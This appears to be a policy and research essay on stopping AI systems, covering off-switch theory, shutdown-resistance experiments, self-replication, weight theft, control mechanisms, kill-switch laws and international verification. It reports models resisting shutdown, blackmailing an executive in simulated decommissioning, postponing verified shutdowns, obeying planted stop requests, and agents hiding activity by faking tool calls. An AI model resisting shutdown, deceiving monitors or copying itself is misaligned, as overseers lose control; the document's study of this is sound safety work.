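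The weights remain on the disks after a power cut, so staff have to remove or erase the disks before restoring power. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before eliminating the threat recreates the original danger, and that a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices.

If the agent already has copies in other data centers, disconnecting one site reduces its computing capacity but does not stop it. Cloud companies could still remove the copies they can find if they all act at about the same time. Once copies run on personal computers in many countries, disconnection comes too late to stop the agent, and Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether shutting it down is technically feasible.

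## Systems that resist shutdown and copies out of reach

Every method described so far for stopping an AI system is easier to use if the system doesn't resist. A capable agent could have a reason to interfere, because it can't finish a task after somebody switches it off. It could also have copies on machines that its operator doesn't control.

### When a system gains from an off-switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the incentive to resist shutdown as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, and it is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain to it. It can act at once, bypassing its off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

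A human who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The value to the robot of leaving the decision to this human is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the possibilities. The first term is what the robot expects if it waits, and the second is the best it can do alone. Suppose a payment is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The average is −2, so a robot on its own would do nothing and get 0. If it waits, the human lets only the good payment through, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting therefore gains the robot 6. If the robot is certain of U, waiting gains it nothing, because it already knows what the human should decide.

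Human error changes the result. The table below uses the same two payoffs, with different levels of robot confidence that the payment is good and a human who errs equally often in both directions.

| Chance the payment is good | Gain from waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
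| 90% | 2 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2% | Acts without asking |

A confident robot thus has reason to overrule a human who makes even a few mistakes. Overruling the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds private information and finds that giving either the human or the robot more information can increase or decrease how much the robot defers.

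All of this assumes the robot is trying to benefit the human. An agent trying to raise a test score, as OpenAI's agents were in July, gains nothing from a human's judgment unless that judgment helps raise the score.

### Learning to avoid the button

An agent that learns by trial and reward can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. On half of its trips outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in because of rain, and it earns nothing. The shutdowns give the robot a reason to stay indoors, although the outdoor work matters more to its owner.

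Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property because it estimates each action's value by assuming the agent will make the best possible choice next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forces it, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. They also proved that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense.

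The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so early in training a press of the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include the methods developers commonly use to train language models.

### What the shutdown theorems assume

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button.

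The first covers an agent that has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't object to tampering in itself. If tampering has no downside for the agent, it will try to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed, whichever outcome it prefers.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent gathers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most 6 of these pairs and must prefer one run to the other in at least 30.

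The third theorem drops the assumption that tampering requires no sacrifice. An agent patient enough to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, make a sacrifice to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The theorems don't show that any existing model has these preferences, but they do imply that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley has explored violating the ranking condition by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each run length and chose between lengths almost at random.

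Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this neutrality can make the agent give up large gains. The agent picks the short run about half the time, no matter how many more coins a longer run would collect. It does lose those coins, but only when it controls its own running time. If the operator sets the length, the same agent does its best within that time.

Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to not eating it, and still drop it when told to. An agent that cares about human preferences would likewise treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because Thornley starts from the possibility that developers will fail to build agents that care in this way. Thorstad replies that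 an agent can be imperfect without being so indifferent that it ignores a warning of catastrophe. This disagreement is about what training produces, so the theorems can't settle it.

### What models do when told to stop

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, according to Perez. While the models were solving a series of maths problems, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Thorstad reports that in the basic version, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

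Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore probably came from conflicting instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because an operator in an emergency may not find the right wording. Perez adds that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their firmest rules.

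Newer models are much better at stopping when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request into recordings of agents working on software and observed the next response. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using three sets of tasks, six wordings and ten positions in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets.

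The table covers the command-line tasks, the set with the highest rate. For the last column, the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, and gave the agent no way to check signatures.

| Model | Ignored a real request it could verify | Ignored a real request it couldn't verify | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
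| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the real ones, but also nearly all the planted false ones. Gemini obeyed most of both kinds, so anyone who can write to a file it reads could probably stop it. Signing requests largely solves this problem, but some models verified a request and still carried on. In recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after a successful check. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

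On the other two sets, most models that failed to stop kept working without explicitly refusing, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss them. Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, a stop request sent to 10,000 agents would leave about 30 running.

These tests measure only how an agent responds after it receives a request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models that read the transcripts easily recognised the command-line tests, but the sessions with real developers looked about as realistic as real use.

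Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In an Anthropic study that Perez cites, leading models facing decommissioning in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for any motive. Nobody has measured how often such misbehaviour happens in ordinary use.

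### Training models to accept shutdown

Developers also try to train models to accept shutdown. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access models, says Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. It defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight, and says this should come first because current models may have flawed values without knowing it. Fable 5's results are consistent with this training but don't prove that it works, because Biyani and colleagues had no version without this training for comparison and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well.

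Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, is stricter. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task. Perez cites a mathematical argument by Benavoli and colleagues for such a ranking. If disobeying a stop only carries a large penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh it, so obeying the stop has to take priority over any reward. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a model trained on a ranking may not follow it reliably.

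Perez also discusses Conitzer's proposal for an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent couldn't achieve this and would do useful work as its second choice, while one strong enough to escape its containment would shut itself down. The scheme helps only if developers then stop building stronger agents. Such an agent might also misbehave to make somebody press the shutdown button, as Thornley's first theorem suggests.

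### Published, stolen and self-made copies

A model's trained acceptance of shutdown is part of its weights, so anyone who has the weights can try to train it away. Published weights are the easiest to obtain. Qwen 3.8 27B, which ignored more verifiable requests than any other model in the table, is an open-weight model. Its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, which is small enough for a good home computer.

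An open-weight model can run on a private machine without anyone else knowing, and Ansari points out that no shared monitoring covers it. Decentralised networks can also split one request among machines in several countries, so each operator handles only a fragment. Open models are not far behind closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and later found that it had narrowed, but the later finding covers progress only up to February 2026, before closed models made larger jumps.

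Closed weights have to be stolen, by people or by an AI system, and the hacking ability this requires has grown quickly. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, AISI reported that both models had compromised a hardened network without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network.

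The test conditions favoured the attackers because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category. None of these results shows that a model could take its own weights from a guarded data centre, but they do make it unwise to rely on a network's defences alone.

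A system could also spread by itself. Biyani and colleagues cite a December 2024 paper by Pan and colleagues, which concluded that frontier systems could already self-replicate. An agent running on an open-weight model can copy it by downloading the weights, but obtaining chips to run the copy is harder. An agent running on a closed model normally has no access to the weights, which stay on the provider's servers.

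Responders have to act quickly once a system starts copying itself. If every copy makes another every two days, one copy becomes 1,024 in 20 days. Deleting half the copies after each doubling only keeps the number constant, so responders have to find and delete more than half every two days to reduce it. Copies in a country that refuses to help go on doubling until they run out of chips.

### Four adversaries against twenty controls

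Ansari tested the twenty inference-time mechanisms against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners, each at three levels of capability. The table shows how many were rated adequate against two of these groups.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Providers designed many of these controls to restrain users, and a deployer that runs its own servers can leave them out. Against a state-level deployer, Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective: attestation of which model is running, signed tool calls and rate limits. Even this may be generous, because a signature can show who made a call but doesn't stop it. Ansari credits rate limits on the grounds that a deployer must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with its own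 data centers may not need one.

Fine-tuning by itself removes only the controls trained into the weights. Gates and sandboxes in the surrounding program remain unless the fine-tuner also controls that program, and separate filters, account limits and suspension remain unless the fine-tuner controls the whole platform. A person who runs open weights on a private machine controls the weights, the program and the platform.

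### Controls that don't need the system's cooperation

Perez points out that a model acts only through the program that runs it, so staff can stop that program by ordinary means, whatever the model writes. The table separates the need for the model's cooperation from the need for its operator's cooperation.

| Control | Needs the model to cooperate | Needs its operator to cooperate | Effect on a copy elsewhere |
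|---|---|---|---|
| Stop request | Yes | Yes | None unless the request reaches it |
| Trained acceptance of shutdown | Yes | Yes, by not retraining the model | Lasts until somebody retrains it |
| Policy gate, or ending the program | No | Yes | None |
| Revoking a credential or closing an account | No | No, if the issuing service acts | Blocks that service only |
| Chip licence | No | No | Works only on chips with the lock |
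| Cutting power or network | No | No, if others can cut the supply | Works only at sites that officials find |

An agent can still attack a control that doesn't need its cooperation, much as OpenAI's agents took over the package store. Controls that stop an agent should therefore run on separate systems, with credentials the agent never handles.

When a copy runs on a private computer without chip locks, the remaining controls are at the services it tries to use. A bank can close its account, a cloud company can refuse to rent it servers, and a victim can change a stolen password. These measures limit what the copy can do but don't stop it from running.

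## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

A bank can close a rogue copy's account on its own authority, but if a company refuses to stop a system, or would lose money by stopping it, somebody else needs the legal power to order the stop. Lawmakers have begun to write such powers, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

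### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four things about any arrangement for stopping a technology, and compares the answers for AI agents with those for three older machines.

| | What can people interrupt? | Who may do it? | What evidence is enough? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The steps, by a button that is usually safe to press | Anyone present | A hazard in plain sight | Anyone's |
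| Chemical plant | The process, in stages | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Limits that standards and licences set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
| Railway | Trains, through brakes, signals and alarms along the line | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also decide | Triggers in the rulebook for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of the system, at several sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgment | Divided among the companies and users, with no legal means of combining it |

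A stop can fail even when the rules on who may order it, and on what evidence, look good. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

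In the June dispute over Fable and Mythos, Anthropic could cut off access, but the company and the government disagreed about the other three questions.

### Seven laws out of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Two are Chinese and two Korean; the others are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to a customer's use of it. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated.

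The count somewhat overstates the gap. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one gives seven out of 28. Several others are voluntary documents that could not bind anyone. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, where regulators do have stopping powers. California, for example, suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. For general-purpose software agents, though, there are few stopping powers beyond those in the seven.

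| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | None stated | At once, if the stop button works |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The deployer, by suspending its own use | Reason to think that use according to the instructions presents a risk | No deadline for suspending; must inform others "without undue delay" |
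| EU, Article 79 | A national market authority | It finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules | The company gets up to 15 working days before the authority steps in |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission, by requesting that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission's judgment | No deadline |
| Korea, Article 60 of the older act | The head of any central government agency, by a request to the developer, user or provider | Imminent harm to life or body | No deadline |
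| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer and provider; the state authority may also require suspension | A serious incident | Companies must act "promptly" |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | The provider stops illegal output; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; then refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances | Providers must act "promptly"; regulators set a period for corrections |
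| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | The provider limits or stops the service; regulators may order it to stop | A major security threat; then refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Regulators set a period for corrections |

Europe has the most provisions, but no public authority there may press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Authorities can instead act on whether a product may stay on the market, but this can take fifteen working days, while OpenAI's agents needed only 13 hours to gain administrator access at Hugging Face. The Commission's request under Article 93 is binding in effect, since refusing it can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' turnover) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

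In Europe, the duty to act can also pass to a company less able to stop the system. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider. The firm that built the system, and may still run it, then owes the new provider information and technical access, but under the Act that help is mainly for proving compliance.

Korea's trigger has the advantage of not depending on the company's judgment, since a company must comply with an agency's request unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend, not require, that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could tell a company to use one it never built. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated body prepares to use it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026,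 lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who must do what. Oddly, it lets the authority act earlier against some old systems than against new ones. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance. During that period the authority may suspend them if it finds a risk of serious harm, whereas suspension under Article 12 requires that a serious incident has occurred.

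The Chinese rules mainly concern what a service tells its users. They let regulators suspend a service, but usually only after warnings and an order to correct. Under the 2026 rules, the fines for refusing to comply are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if people's lives or health are harmed. They also require a provider that stops a service because of a security threat to keep the relevant records, which no other law in the survey does.

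### American reports, promises and proposals

American law currently requires reports of dangerous AI incidents but does not give the recipients power to stop the danger. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027. The deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, when someone might well want to halt the model. Neither state's law gives the office that receives the report authority to halt it.

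Federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government see advanced models up to 30 days before they are released to other trusted partners, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 29 September the president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president called "morally binding". The accord contains nothing about halting a system. It recommends four layers of control in each company: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

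The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when each company would delay or withhold a model, but none provides for stopping one that is already running. DW pointed out after the July attack that promises about what a company will release also do not cover models still in testing.

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. The bill would have extended this duty to some operators of computing clusters. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

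The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) goes further by giving a public official power over running systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu wanted it passed in 2026 because closed models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By early October it had not moved past a subcommittee, and Perez counts it among the proposals that have not become law.

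The bill would cover a company if all of the following hold:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside the second condition. Also, $100 million buys more computation as prices fall, so the amount of computation needed to reach the threshold would rise over time. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct both problems.

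Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous", but the bill's text is narrower. The Secretary must find one of four events:

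- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

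Perez is only partly right that this power reacts to completed incidents and can't be used against imminent harm. Three of the four events require no harm, so the Secretary could act against a model that had deceived its monitors but had not yet hurt anyone. The fourth event is so broad that an agent that reorganizes the wrong folder might qualify. The requirement that an order be proportionate would then be the main safeguard against an excessive response.

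A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is a serious threat to a firm with $500 million in revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company with more than

365 × $20 million = $7.3 billion

a year in revenue from the system would take in more each day than the maximum penalty. For the largest developers, the stronger threat is that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

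### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

Sponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it is doubtful whether the bill would cover that attack. Their published draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had identified the source of the attack.

The agents meet two of the four descriptions, because they pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and hid what they were doing by faking tool calls. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" carries no such condition. A court might well reject that answer, since Hugging Face was never part of the test,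 but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency. Congress could do so by adding that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone who has not agreed to the test.

Whether the bill applies is also open to dispute because OpenAI never offered the research model behind most of the trouble to customers or earned revenue from it. The bill would probably still apply, because OpenAI qualifies through its public models and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. But an order could not have come in time to stop the attack. The Secretary would have had nobody to send it to until OpenAI traced the attack to itself on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and by then the attack was over. An order could still have sped up the search for the remaining copies inside OpenAI, which took until 29 July, and had an outsider verify the result.

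The EU AI Act's duties to provide a stop button and to suspend use apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan, and a hacking test probably isn't one. The Commission's power under Article 93 does cover general-purpose models, but it is a power to restrict, withdraw or recall them from the market, and the research model was never on the market. The Commission could have asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from European customers, but that would have hurt the customers without stopping the agents in OpenAI's network.

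The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models lists loss of control as a risk, including a model's self-replication and deception, but the company that signs the code decides whether the risk is acceptable. The American bill would come closer to creating a usable power to order a stop in this case, if Congress passes it and fixes the exclusion.

### Stopping too late and stopping too much

Aviation regulators have faced the same choice with better evidence. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on the 11th, the European regulator on the 12th and the US regulator on the 13th. None waited for a finding about the cause. The US grounding lasted until November 2020, and each aircraft could fly again only after specified repairs. Acting on preliminary evidence but requiring proof before a restart makes sense when a day's delay may kill hundreds of people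 and airlines can use other planes.

It makes less sense when many people depend on the system being stopped. In 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire in a parked locomotive and shut down its engine, following railway instructions. The engine had been supplying the train's air brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes. The train, carrying 7.7 million litres of oil, rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. An official who shuts down a model may likewise not know what depends on it.

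The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the harm a shutdown could do to those who depend on the system. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. But an emergency order has to be proportionate only to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and this test doesn't mention the hospitals or firms that would lose the service. The company must warn users as soon as practicable after it receives the order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown as it happens. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about business continuity. Requiring the Secretary to weigh the harm to dependants in each order would add little burden, although in a fast emergency the Secretary would often have to guess.

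A stop can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt, so winning in court may not end a stop. An article that Perez cites puts the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The job figure also covers the period of the spill itself, so the moratorium may not explain all of it.

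**Appeal.** Under the House bill, the Secretary who issued the order is the first to review it. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order sensibly stays in force throughout, since otherwise any company could delay a stop by appealing. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no time limit on the order, so a mistaken order could last for weeks.

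An official could abuse the power to order a stop for political ends, such as punishing a company that had criticised the government or helping a competitor. The bill offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and to explain the decision to Congress. But it exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from disclosure laws, so outsiders might be unable to tell a justified order from a vindictive one. The June directive against Anthropic had the same weakness, because the government published no specific finding to support it. A short public statement of reasons, with technical details removed, would help outsiders judge such orders.

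The bill provides no compensation for mistaken stops. Compensating companies for every mistaken stop would make officials hesitate to order justified ones, but with no compensation at all, the loss stays with customers who had no part in the incident and no say in the order. It would be fairer to compensate only those customers, and only when a court finds that the Secretary had no reasonable basis for the order. Large developers can more easily bear the loss from a mistaken stop, and they gain from the public trust that a working stop power might bring.

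### Capacity, emergency power and evidence

The first of Perez's three proposed reforms would require every party that controls a point where an agent can be halted to keep the means of halting it. This follows from the incident record, in which agentic systems usually lacked the technology for a stop. The parties would also have to agree on an interruption plan before deployment, because none of them can stop everything alone.

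Voluntary cooperation has had some success before. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. Members could leave if they disliked a decision, and one participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The second reform is therefore an emergency power over infrastructure, which no AI law in the survey covers. An agency could order cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity in order to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

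- identify the activity and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
- set out the conditions for restarting and who may certify them.

Affected parties would get a prompt review. These limits address most of the objections to the House bill, which has no expiry date or restart conditions. The power would still be hard to use narrowly. A cloud company can see which customer rents a server but often not which of the customer's programs is the dangerous agent, so it may have to cut off the whole customer. The power would also reach only companies that the agency's government can compel.

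An agency with this power would still need evidence to justify an order, and most of that evidence belongs to the developer. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and be able to hide evidence. It responds by demanding very high standards of evidence, but these won't help much if the system can falsify the evidence.

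The third reform is to give outsiders enforceable access to models, tests and safety arguments, with a right to contest the findings and get an answer from the authority. Existing arrangements don't go this far. The EU's scientific panel can warn of a dangerous model but needs the Commission to compel a company to open it for inspection. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 with up to five independent organisations that verify AI models, but developers can decline to take part, and the state can't use the evidence in its enforcement cases. California and Connecticut protect some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, which may bring out evidence that inspectors wouldn't know to request.

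Banks, hospitals and other deployers are another source of evidence, since they often see a system fail before its developer does. Perez would let them see the provider's test records and would require the authority to answer credible evidence from them with a reasoned decision by a fixed date. Deployers would also report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, whereas the EU Act currently requires them to inform the provider first. This change would be the easiest of these reforms, because deployers already have to report to both.

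## How states could verify what other states are running

A government can require its own companies, but not foreign ones, to hand over test records and logs. If two rival states agreed not to run a certain kind of model, each would need another way to show that its data centers were complying. Giving foreign inspectors full access would show whether they were, but it would also expose model weights, users' messages and perhaps military secrets.

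*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four claims for the inspecting state, or verifier, to check. A state can cheat through any one gap, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

| Claim to check | How a state might cheat | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work is what really ran | The log names a permitted model, but a banned one produced the answers | Attestation, mathematical proofs, recomputation |
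| The declared work obeys the rules | The state openly declares a model that lacks a required approval and hopes nobody notices | Tests of the model on secured machines |
| The declared chips did nothing else | The banned model runs at night and never enters the log | Devices that record network traffic or power use |
| No large group of chips is undeclared | The state builds a secret data center | Supply records, inspections, satellite images, informants |

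"Verifying International Agreements on AI" argues that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. One uses features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage. But it says that states could probably cheat the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Counting chips and sites

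Each state would start by declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. This is less sensitive than declaring what the chips do. As Baker and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Supply records are the easiest check on these declarations. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so the declarations should roughly match its production figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips have gone. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments or to inspecting data centers periodically. Inspectors could detect chips that disappear after delivery by tracking a random sample from the factory until the chips are destroyed. Chips sold before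 the agreement would be harder to trace.

Inspectors could also check a data center against its plans during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden server room.

Satellite images can find large sites and give a rough idea of their capacity. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), analysts at Epoch AI measured the rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, since the heat it can remove limits how much computing equipment a building can run. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment. Another group of nearly identical buildings had far fewer cooling towers and probably held no powerful AI chips. Coloured traces of moving fans showed which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions water vapour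 above the towers and cars parked outside.

The analysts used estimates of Huawei's sales to convert megawatts into a number of chips. They estimated that the campus had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. With a range that wide, tens of thousands of chips could go undetected, and the images don't show what the chips compute.

A state could build a secret site underground or underwater, but builders, suppliers and engineers would know about it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A small deployment of a finished model is easier to keep secret because it needs only a few people, and automation may reduce that number further.

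### Proving what a chip computed

Suppose an agreement lets a data center serve model A but not model B. With attestation, each chip in the data center uses its built-in secret key to sign a record of which model and inputs produced each output, and the verifier checks the signature. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a verifier test a model without seeing its weights. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and AISI has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

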